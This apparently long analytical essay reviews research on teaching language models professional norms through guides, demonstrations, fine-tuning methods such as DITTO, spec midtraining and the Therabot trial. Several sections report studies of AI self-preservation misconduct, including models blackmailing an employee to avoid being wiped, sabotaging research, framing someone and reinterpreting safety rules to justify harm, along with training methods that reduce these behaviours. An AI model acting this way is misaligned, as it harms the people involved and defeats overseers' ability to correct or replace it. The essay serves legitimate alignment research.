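The scores for the experts' replies are a reason for caution. GPT-4o rated its replies under the conversation guide 0.675 points higher than the experts'. The experts scored only about 0.04 points above GPT-4o with no guide. In Wang's test, by contrast, human teachers had rated the experts' replies twice as highly as those of unguided GPT-4. The two results needn't conflict, since the models, raters and scales all differ, but they give very different impressions of how good the experts were.

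A change in the definition of usefulness may be part of the reason. Cho and colleagues added that a useful reply leads pupils to correct themselves and doesn't give away the answer. The teachers had written their replies before this rule existed. The one who counted down from 15 to 9 worked out the answer for the pupil, and would presumably lose points for it. This may be a good rule for teaching, but outscoring experts on a rule they weren't trying to follow is a smaller achievement than doing their job better than they do.

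The general-knowledge guide also did about as well as the teachers' guide in both studies. Several months of interviews therefore produced a guide that was not measurably better than what GPT-4o could write without them. The four teachers may have explained themselves badly. They may also have had little to add, because teachers have already published a great deal about correcting mistakes and GPT-4o was probably trained on much of it. Interviews could be more useful for norms that practitioners have written less about.

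Cho and colleagues also tried advice unrelated to their tutors. One example was "Positive Ways of Correcting Students", a list of tips for any subject from a Georgia Highlands College web page. GPT-4o's overall score with these tips was statistically indistinguishable from its score with the conversation guide, though its replies were 0.40 points less useful and 0.31 points more caring. Whoever wrote the tips was evidently able to explain how to be caring, which undercuts the claim in the paper's title, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

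The conversation guide was clearly more useful than the generic tips, and it also beat tips for writing tutors, even after the researchers swapped in mathematical terms. When GPT-4o could search all 420 training conversations instead of reading 320, the resulting guide also beat the generic tips overall. These comparisons suggest that the conversation guide combined roughly the teachers' usefulness with the web page's warmth.

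### Other models and human tutors

Cho and colleagues varied the number of conversations that GPT-4o read, from 320 down to one. With only one to three, the replies scored near or below the experts', and the scores varied a lot. These scores were lower than the average for the guide based on no conversations, so a tiny sample may have misled GPT-4o about what the experts were doing. With more conversations, the scores rose above the experts' and levelled off. The researchers take this curve as evidence that GPT-4o learned how experts decide and didn't just copy their style. But copying style could produce the same curve, because a model would also need several examples to learn a style.

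The main results held when Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, scored the same replies. The researchers then repeated the first study with two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each of which wrote its own guides and replies and scored them. The conversation guide again beat the teachers' guide. However, the three guides that the models wrote, including the one based on no conversations, no longer differed significantly.

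This weakens the case that behaviour was what mattered. A stronger model may already have learned what the conversations would have taught it. Both Claude models' training data also extends long past the date when Wang and colleagues published their guide and conversations, so it may include them.

An older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, gave the opposite result. The teachers' guide led to better replies than any guide the model wrote, and the model's own conversation guide was no better than having no guide. A developer with a weak model would therefore do better to ask the experts for a guide.

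Cho and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's scores against ratings from eight student tutors, who had almost three years' experience on average. The tutors rated 40 replies on the same three criteria without knowing their source. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the tutors' was 0.79 for caring, 0.54 for usefulness and 0.71 overall, where 1 means both put the replies in the same order and 0 means their orders were unrelated.

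That is good evidence that GPT-4o can identify the replies tutors would consider kind, and so that the gain in caring is real. It is much weaker evidence for the ranking of the guides, because the 40 replies came from seven sources, and about six replies per source is far too few to detect a difference of a quarter of a point. A better check would have been to show tutors pairs of replies, one based on each guide, and ask which they would rather send. Nobody in either project measured whether pupils learned more.

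### Training on a handful of examples

A developer can also leave out the guide and train on the behaviour itself. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2025) introduced DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten demonstrations from one person. It treats anything the person wrote as better than anything the model would have written in its place.

1. Briefly fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, stopping before it memorises them.
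2. Have the model write several replies of its own to each prompt, usually ten.
3. Pair each demonstration with the model's attempts at the same prompt, and mark the demonstration as the better one.
4. Train the model on these pairs, then return to step 2 with the improved model.

Seven demonstrations with ten attempts each give 70 pairs per round, and the person doesn't have to judge any of them. The method also keeps old attempts and assumes that the model improves each round, which gives a full ranking:

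demonstrations ≥ latest attempts ≥ earlier attempts ≥ … ≥ first attempts

In training, 70% of the pairs compared a demonstration with a current attempt, 20% compared a demonstration with an older attempt, and 10% compared a newer attempt with an older one. The assumption that attempts improve steadily can be wrong, since in one test the second round was slightly worse than the first.

For each pair, training reduces this loss:

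loss = −log σ(α × log[p(better) / p₀(better)] − α × log[p(worse) / p₀(worse)])

p is the probability that the current model gives a text, and p₀ is the probability that the model gave it at the end of step 1. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting α, which was 0.05 in the main experiments, controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. At first p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the demonstration becomes 100 times more probable under the model and the model's own attempt becomes 100 times less probable, the loss falls to about 0.49.

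Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the demonstrations more likely, while DITTO's loss also makes the model's own habits, such as opening an email with "I hope this message finds you well", less likely. DITTO therefore teaches whatever distinguishes the person from the model's default, including mannerisms. Training would push the model away from its own attempt even if that attempt was already as good as the demonstration.

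In one set of tests, DITTO won 70.1% of comparisons when the model wrote new attempts throughout training, but only 57.3% when it wrote them all at the start. DAgger, the older method of correcting a learner's mistakes, also relies on the learner's latest behaviour, but it needs an expert to respond every time. DITTO reuses the same few examples, which takes much less of the expert's time but provides no new information about what the expert would do.

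### Sixteen people and their emails

Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 people through Twitter, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting models. Each chose four email-writing tasks and, for two of them, supplied two demonstrations apiece. They could start from GPT-4's drafts, but often changed nearly half of the text. They also wrote instructions for GPT-4 and kept revising them. Then they compared emails for the other two tasks without knowing which method had produced them.

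The published results differ somewhat from those in the preprint, *Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024). The table shows how often people preferred each method's emails.

| Method | Published paper | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, task only | 27.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 with the person's own instructions | 46.9% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 with the four demonstrations in its prompt | 51.6% | 48.1% |
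| Ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 55.5% | 60.1% |
| DITTO | 68.8% | 72.1% |

The published paper's introduction gives DITTO a lead of 27.9 percentage points over people's own instructions, which matches the preprint's table, but the published table gives 21.9 points. Either lead is large, and more impressive because DITTO trained Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4.

But this compares training with prompting as well as demonstrations with instructions, because nobody trained a model on the participants' instructions. It is fairer to compare GPT-4 prompted with a person's instructions to GPT-4 prompted with the same person's examples. Each method took part in 128 comparisons, and the examples won 66 while the instructions won 60. That difference is far too small to show that examples convey more. Most of DITTO's advantage seems to come from how it uses the demonstrations.

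People may also find it easier to express a preference by editing a draft than by writing instructions from scratch. A person who sees a stiff opening line knows at once that it is wrong, as MYCIN's doctors did with a bad prescription. The participants might have written better instructions if someone had asked them to explain each edit.

Personal style is easy to test this way because each participant is the authority on their own. But a professional norm belongs to a group, so an oncologist's colleagues may reject something she likes about her own messages. The models are also old. GPT-4 tended to fall back on its usual style whatever the prompt, and newer models may follow a page of instructions well enough to shrink DITTO's lead.

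Some models trained with DITTO also lost other abilities. When asked for a program, they replied, "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues solved this by switching off the added training for unrelated requests. A hospital could do the same if it could reliably tell which conversations called for the oncologist's manner.

### Corrections from course staff

*Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, by Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, describes a more recent experiment on something closer to a professional norm, because a whole teaching team shared the standard. Teaching assistants on a university probability course saw two suggested comments on each student's answer, one from GPT-4o and one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They could pick one, edit it or write their own. After each assignment, the researchers trained the Llama model on these choices with the same kind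 of loss as DITTO, treating any comment an assistant had edited or written as better than both suggestions.

Course staff had helped to develop the written prompts. Ten current or former staff members then compared comments without knowing their source. They preferred the small model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time, and found neither suitable 3% of the time. Those who preferred the small model's comments often found them more specific and encouraging, while those who preferred GPT-4o's liked their brevity.

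The small model also had written instructions in its prompt, so the experiment compares instructions plus staff choices with instructions alone. The result suggests that the staff's choices reflected preferences missing from the prompts. It can't show whether the staff could have stated those preferences, because nobody studied the choices and rewrote the prompts to match.

Woodrow and colleagues had started with ordinary fine-tuning on comments from past courses. Staff rated that model's comments 2.82 out of 5 for insight, about the same as GPT-4o's 2.79, and noticed that it often just repeated the assistants' model solution. The version trained on choices and edits scored 3.13, but it was also trained on more data, so the contrast between good and bad comments may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a hospital that has oncologists correct a model's drafts should keep the rejected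 drafts along with the corrections, since comparing them shows what the doctors found wrong even when nobody wrote down why.

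## Fine-tuning experiments with demonstrations, rules and reasons

The teaching assistants improved a model without explaining their choices, so it is unclear how much more it would have learned from explanations. Researchers at Anthropic tested a similar question in 2026. Thousands of examples of good conduct improved their model only slightly, while examples that also gave ethical reasons removed most of the misconduct. Training a model on documents about a norm before showing it any examples can also help a lot, though other groups found the benefit inconsistent or easy to undo. Nearly all of this work started from norms that were already written down, so it provides limited evidence about unwritten ones.

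### Ten thousand examples of good conduct

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional workplaces where a model could protect itself or advance its goals by doing something plainly wrong. In one scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models tried to blackmail him.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained this behaviour out of its later models. Many of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

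The researchers first tried plain demonstrations. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, and they kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't do the wrong thing. Fine-tuning on these transcripts cut misconduct only to 15%.

The researchers then added an instruction to the assistant's prompt for generating the responses in the transcripts. The best version told it to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The responses now reasoned about ethics instead of simply passing over the temptation. The researchers then deleted this instruction and trained the model only on the responses. The table gives the size of each training set in tokens, which are words and word fragments.

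| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | 85 million | about 1% |

The results were similar when they cut the sets they compared to 8,000 transcripts each, so quantity doesn't explain the gap.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their published excerpts suggest that the comparison doesn't fully separate the two. In a transcript made without the extra instruction, the assistant explains its refusal to sabotage a rival system only with a sentence about its integrity. In one made with the instruction, the assistant works through its obligations, notes that altering the data would falsify records, and plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The second assistant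 reasons more, but it also behaves better, because it does something constructive about an unfair situation. A stricter test would remove the reasoning from these transcripts and keep the actions.

Still, it makes sense that reasons would help. A transcript in which an assistant ignores an opportunity for blackmail fits "respect people's privacy", but it also fits "stick to the assigned task" and "ignore gossip in emails". A model that learned either of the last two rules might still frame someone for a crime if the task seemed to require it.

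### Advice for people with dilemmas

Training a model on near-copies of a test can fix its behavior on that test without improving it much elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a set of conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In each conversation, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one randomly chosen example, a security architect at a power grid asks about automated defences against hackers. Staff must currently approve any response that could affect more than 10% of the network, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating small, reversible measures while people keep control of the larger ones.

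Training on 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct as much as training on the set of workplace scenarios, which was 28 times larger. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated check of its behaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

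The researchers made the advice set in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, into short sections.
2. For each section, a model invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and rewrote it to be more realistic.
5. Claude answered it, with an added instruction encouraging it to follow the constitution.
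6. Claude read the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

They then left out one step at a time. When they skipped rewriting the user's message (step 4), the misconduct rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full version. When they skipped rewriting the answer (step 6), it was 19%, barely better than with no training. So training on thoughtful-sounding answers to the right questions reduced misconduct very little unless Claude had first revised those answers against a written text.

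Step 6 supplied both the text and the revision, so it is unclear which produced the result. Google DeepMind, whose team built its conversations in a similar way, also considers critique and rewriting the most important stage, and advises developers on a budget to save their best model for it. A hospital could similarly have experienced oncologists revise sample answers using a good guide. The model would then learn the guide entirely through demonstrations.

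### Reading about the norm first

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that a model without relevant training falls back on what it absorbed in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one of their scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. So they also used synthetic document training, with generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large collection of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

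Stories can include a character's thoughts, so they show reasons as well as actions. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories showed an AI handling difficult conversations with good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries and keeping calm. The researchers don't know whether that theme mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

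*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used documents to test whether reasons change what a model learns from identical examples. A model spec is the same kind of document as a constitution.

1. They wrote two specs that endorsed the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One justified them by affordability and the other by loyalty to American culture.
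2. They generated documents about each spec, and trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each collection.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed those cheese preferences.
4. They asked both about subjects that had nothing to do with cheese.

The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on the documents and then on conversations about cheese. One would expect these results if models, like lawyers reading precedents, use the reasons given for past cases to decide new ones.

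Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They point out that documents praising America could make a model more pro-American with no help from the cheese. To show that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations, the two together must do more than the sum of their separate effects:

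interaction = both − cheese only − documents only + neither

Suppose a model's pro-America score is 0.50 with neither, 0.52 with cheese only, 0.60 with documents only and 0.70 with both. The interaction is 0.70 − 0.52 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.08. Here are the interactions they measured:

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
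| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve effects are clearly above zero, one (Gemma on America) is marginal, and the other five could easily be zero. Nemo showed the strongest effect for affordability and none for America, while Llama showed the opposite pattern. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the materials, so part of the inconsistency may be noise. Reasons can determine which lesson a model draws from an example, but at this scale a developer couldn't rely on them to do so.

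### Misconduct in two Qwen models

Li and colleagues also tried their method on misconduct. Their spec for this explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They generated documents about the spec, trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on them, and then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that followed the spec. The tests put each model in charge of a company's email, where it found out that it might be replaced.

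They compared this with a method based on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced for its reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. OpenAI puts the relevant safety policy in the prompt, has a model reason about it and respond, then removes the policy and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and the response. In a second stage, it rewards good answers, using a grader that can see the policy. OpenAI argues that models trained only on labelled examples have to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior" from them. Li and colleagues used only the fine-tuning stage.

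The table shows how often the models misbehaved in Li and colleagues' tests and when Baines and colleagues retested the same trained models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Retested | Qwen3-32B | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then those conversations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The figures are reliable, and the gain on Qwen2.5 is very large. Training on documents and then on conversations without written reasoning also worked better than training on conversations with it, so the model could learn the reasons from the documents.

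The advantage of training on documents can disappear when demonstrations are plentiful. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstration conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. After training on the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach the same level of misconduct, and Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many when the conversations included written reasoning. With the largest number of conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3's misconduct was close to zero with or without the documents.

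The documents may therefore reduce the number of examples needed without teaching anything that enough examples couldn't. Or the test may have become too easy to reveal a difference. The conversations that eventually produced equal results also contained reasoning about the spec, so they don't show that a large number of demonstrations without that reasoning would work as well. Few hospitals could get 80,000 consultations from doctors they admire, let alone have someone explain each one.

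### Rules, more rules and reasons

Developers disagree about how much to rely on rules. Anthropic's constitution, as quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), describes clear rules as predictable but warns that they "fail to anticipate every situation". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends explicit rules on the grounds that the public can inspect and dispute them, and that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs are right. The companies differ only in emphasis, since both include rules and reasons in their documents.

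Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules and was about as long as the second. They then trained Qwen models on equal amounts of documents and conversations based on each spec.

Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Explanations did better than subrules on what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. For example, a model told to protect its company's work might treat that rule as requiring it to sabotage its replacement.

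| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This supports Fuller's view that people need to know what a rule is for even when its words are clear. A model that knows why a rule exists is less able to apply it in ways that defeat its purpose. But the evidence that reasons work better than subrules is much weaker than the evidence that adding either to bare rules helps. Li and colleagues wrote only one version of each spec, so a better set of subrules might have closed the gap on Qwen2.5, and the gap on Qwen3 was already very small.

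Models also learn many sensible rules before fine-tuning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that its model already partly followed rules about honesty, avoiding harm and not gaming evaluations, which made the effects of training harder to see. Its constitutions therefore also include arbitrary preferences, such as one for particular cheeses. A comparison of guides to breaking bad news would have the same problem, because a model that encountered SPIKES in pretraining may do well with any guide.

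### Where the documents did less

Google DeepMind's team adapted both Anthropic methods for Gemini 3 Flash. They started from a short list of good traits and generated documents describing a Gemini that had them, as well as conversations in which an assistant showed them. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four safety tests, with gains from mild to significant. Fine-tuning on the documents improved most of the results and often added to the gains from the conversations.

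For many weeks, the team got nothing useful from the documents, which often damaged the model's general abilities. Training on the documents did make the model much better at listing its supposed values than training on the conversations did. But early versions of the model could recite those values without reliably acting on them, like the medical students who knew what they ought to do on the ward.

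The team thinks several changes made the difference, though it didn't test them separately. It planned each document around which trait the behaviour showed, how it showed it, and why it counted as an example, then rewrote the drafts heavily. It also replaced the bare list of traits with a fuller account that explained how to weigh them against each other and when not to follow them. If every document describes a situation that calls for a trait, the model can learn to show that trait all the time, much as it learned to ask what "1+1" meant.

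OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a mostly negative result. The researchers built on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which found that training small models on extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut misconduct from 45% to 9%. They trained a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, in which fictional AIs choose the right action and the text explains why. They trained a second copy on documents in which AIs choose the wrong action, and a third on neither set. All three copies then received reasoning training, mostly on mathematics, coding and question answering.

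On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, training on documents about bad AIs mostly helped as much as training on documents about good ones. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the averages didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made misconduct more salient to the model without teaching it which side to take.

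These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams did different things.

| Team | What the documents covered | Demonstrations of the norm afterwards | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories | Few in the basic version, many in others | Large |
| Li and colleagues | A spec and its reasons | Yes | Large |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's supposed traits | Yes | Mixed |
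| OpenAI | Fictional AIs facing temptation | None | Faded away from the documents' subject |

OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. The reasoning training that followed rewarded correct answers to problems and did not reinforce what the model had learned about good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour when they tested whether their documents' effect survived reinforcement learning (training on rewards), and the effect lasted. Documents about a model's own principles may also work better than stories about other AIs. These explanations are all plausible, and a comparison across companies can't separate them.

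The behaviour a developer rewards can matter more than the conversations used for training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), about 5% of the training data consisted of conversations that tested a model's concern for people. Rewarding beneficial behaviour in these conversations improved the model on unfamiliar tests of alignment and health, but rewarding general helpfulness in them produced no significant improvement.

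### What a few examples can undo

Baines and colleagues tested how well models retain a lesson from documents when shown contrary examples. They invented a world in which an AI clerk chooses crews for trading ships. Some of the documents they wrote described clerks who follow a charter of rules, and others described clerks who pick the cheapest crew. They trained separate copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of text for each kind of clerk.

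They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the copy that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter 13% of the time, though in conversation it still explained and endorsed the charter as readily as before.

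This result is weaker evidence against written guidelines than it seems, because the 164 examples were the only ones among the 8,192 in the fine-tuning data that bore on which principle to prefer. Documents also gave some protection in a more realistic test. When Baines and colleagues mixed 2% contrary examples into the Qwen2.5 conversations, misconduct rose from 6% to 31% in the model that had read the spec and reached 65% in one that hadn't.

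Professional records may well resemble the clerk's examples. Most decisions in a prosecutor's files would be the same under the official policy and under "do what the police want". The few cases where the two policies differ could be the ones in which somebody gave in to pressure. A model trained on a good guide and then on unfiltered files could therefore describe the guide accurately but make the decisions the police want.

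### Rules that nobody demonstrates

Written guidelines are most useful if they cover situations that the examples don't. Baines and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning examples that illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time when it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% when it hadn't. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed clerks applying those two clauses with general descriptions, so part of the gain came from examples in the documents.

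Results were worse with an invented programming language. The models were fine-tuned on examples of only some of its features, and as training went on they became less likely to use the rest, perhaps because the examples suggested that the rest weren't needed.

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, found a way to help models learn more from instructions. They used short computer programs and artificial grammars, where they could check every answer. A model could learn what a new program would do from its text alone if they also trained it on other programs together with worked examples. Training it to predict the new program's text wasn't enough by itself. In one test, a single program listing taught Qwen3-14B about as much as 100 worked examples of that program. The method could work whether the worked examples of other programs came before or after the new listing.

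Demonstrations here seem to teach a model how instructions of a certain kind turn into behaviour, and a written instruction then supplies the content for a new case. If professional norms work the same way, a developer could record oncologists applying some parts of a guide and leave other parts in writing. Cook and colleagues found that their method also reduced the bias that arises when examples are concentrated on a few common cases, as they often are in real records.

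However, the models learned algorithms more easily from code than from ordinary English, and guides for doctors are written in ordinary English. The trained models also followed instructions less reliably than models given the instructions in their prompt.

Developers can avoid some of this unreliability by turning a rule into examples of behaviour before training. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) gave models a simple rule about sets of three numbers, recorded their judgements, and trained them to make the same judgements without the rule. The two models tested scored 0.83 and 0.88, compared with 0.84 and 0.88 when the rule was in the prompt. Training on facts as plain text worked much less well, as recall in conversation was 30%, compared with 80% when the facts were in the prompt. Deliberative alignment and Anthropic's added instructions also train models on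 behaviour produced with the guideline present, so they can teach a guideline only as well as the model could already follow it.

### From blackmail to bedside manner

The misconduct experiments compared ways of teaching a written text, because researchers wrote a constitution or spec and models then generated the demonstrations from it. Those demonstrations could draw on the text and on what the model had already learned, but not on knowledge that only experienced practitioners have. Recordings of an admired oncologist, for example, might include a well-judged pause that no guide describes. So the finding that plain demonstrations taught little doesn't show that expert demonstrations would also teach little.

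The norms were also easy to explain. Claude didn't need to learn that blackmail is wrong. In a sample of its reasoning from before the training, it recognised that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because the stakes were high. Reasons could help by connecting the situation to something it already understood. The reason for an oncologist's pause, "She needs time to take it in", also draws on something a model understands, but the model must still judge how much time she needs. Tests for blackmail and sabotage would not detect an oncologist's failure to pause while telling a weeping patient her prognosis.

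OpenAI puts a lot of weight on explicit rules, but its Model Spec also includes short sample answers, partly to show the tone and style it wants, "which can be difficult to convey in prose". OpenAI also doesn't expect rules to capture everything important about a model's behaviour, and gives communicating uncertainty well as one exception.

Reasons may still help teach tacit norms when experts can't say what caused their own behaviour. The reasons that helped Claude were justifications it wrote for a good response in the light of a text, not reports of what had caused anyone's behaviour. An oncologist who doesn't know why she paused could still watch the recording and explain why pausing was right, or a colleague could do it for her. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers didn't know why they had picked a pair of stockings, but that lack of insight is a smaller problem for justifying a choice than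 for explaining how it came about.

The explanation still has to fit other cases, because the cheese experiment suggests that a model can apply a stated reason to subjects its author never considered. Suppose the oncologist fell silent because her patient's breathing had quickened, but says that silence shows respect. A model trained on her explanation might fall silent with everyone, including a man who has just heard that his scan is clear.

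A developer could also ask a model to supply the missing reasons. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) warns that reasoning written backwards from a fixed answer may "merely justify" it. For example, a model told that a prosecutor dropped the bank clerk's case could argue fluently for dropping it, and would argue just as fluently for charging the clerk if the file recorded a charge.

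As a safeguard, the developer could hold back some of the prosecutor's files and use each proposed reason to predict what she decided in them. A reason is worth putting in the training data if it predicts her decisions well and her colleagues would defend it. To find out whether the reasons help, the developer could train one model on her files with the matching reasons and another on the same files with the reasons shuffled between cases. If the two models handle new cases equally well, the reasons added only length and a thoughtful tone to the training data.

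## Trials and field studies of systems trained on professional conversations

A few systems built from professional conversations have been tested with real patients and customers. Therabot, a therapy chatbot, performed poorly when trained on recordings of therapists and well when trained on dialogues its developers wrote using treatment manuals. In customer support, assistants trained on past chats have helped the weakest and newest staff most. But these studies mainly measured symptoms, speed and satisfaction, and a professional can do well on all three while breaking the profession's norms.

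### Three training sets for one chatbot

Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, began developing Therabot at Dartmouth College in 2019. Jacobson describes its development in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem?

The team first trained a model on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online mental health forums, because research on groups such as cancer survivors suggests that hearing from people with the same troubles helps. But the model learned to answer like another depressed person on a forum. When the team told it "I'm feeling depressed" and asked what to do, it replied, in Jacobson's paraphrase, that it could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

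The team then switched to thousands of videos made for training psychotherapists, which showed sessions with consenting patients or with actors. The new model's response to the same question was "mm hmm". Within about five turns, its responses often traced the user's problems to their mother or parents. The team's clinicians were happy with about one response in ten.

A therapist who says "mm hmm" is also nodding and watching the patient's face, which a text chat can't convey. The training objective may have made the problem worse. If a therapist says "mm hmm" in 10% of her turns and never repeats any other sentence, "mm hmm" is her most probable reply, even though she says something more useful in the other 90%.

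For the third attempt, the staff wrote the conversations themselves. They used manuals for treatments that had succeeded in randomised trials, mostly forms of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They went through each manual chapter by chapter and chose the techniques that would work in a chat. Then they invented a patient with a problem and a personality, and wrote both sides of the dialogue. A colleague reviewed every dialogue before the model trained on it. By mid-2022, the team judged about 90% of the model's responses to be exactly what it wanted.

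The developers spent the next two years trying to provoke harmful replies. Earlier versions, for example, would help a user lose weight without accounting for the possibility that the user had an eating disorder. Whenever the team found a bad reply, it added training dialogues with a better one, much as DAgger adds corrections of a learner's own mistakes to its training data. About 100 people spent more than 100,000 hours in total on the project.

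### Demonstrations written from manuals

Therabot's history gives some support to both demonstrations and written guidelines, so it doesn't settle much between them. Therabot learned from examples, but examples of real therapists at work had failed, and the ones that succeeded came from a manual.

The manuals supplied the techniques and the order in which to use them. The writers had to turn an instruction such as "schedule a rewarding activity" into words that a depressed person might accept, and whatever they knew about doing this tactfully went into the dialogues without anyone stating it as a rule. But the writers were postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates, so much of what they added was probably ordinary tact rather than the tacit knowledge of veteran therapists.

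The jump from one good response in ten to nine in ten has several possible causes. As training data for a chatbot, the written dialogues had three advantages over the videos: they suited a chat window, followed tested treatments and had passed a review. A fairer test of demonstrations would have used transcripts of good therapists working by text, which would have suited the chat window without involving any manual. A fair test of guidelines would have given a model only the manuals. This would probably have failed before 2022, when models followed long instructions poorly, but it might work now.

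The team that wrote the dialogues also judged the results, so a model that reproduced the team's idea of good therapy would have scored well even if other therapists disliked it.

### The trial

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's 2025 paper, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, reports a trial of the finished system in 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

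Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. These figures compare users with their own starting points, and people who seek treatment at a bad time often improve anyway. The comparison with the waitlist is better evidence, and it shows that users improved significantly more in all three groups, after both four and eight weeks. Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist.

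In *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), Jacobson told The Dartmouth that people on the waitlist were free to look for other therapy. This would tend to make Therabot's advantage look smaller. But comparing Therabot with a waitlist can't establish what caused the improvement. Therabot's users expected help, could talk to it in the middle of the night, and knew that staff were reading their messages, so they might have improved with any pleasant chatbot.

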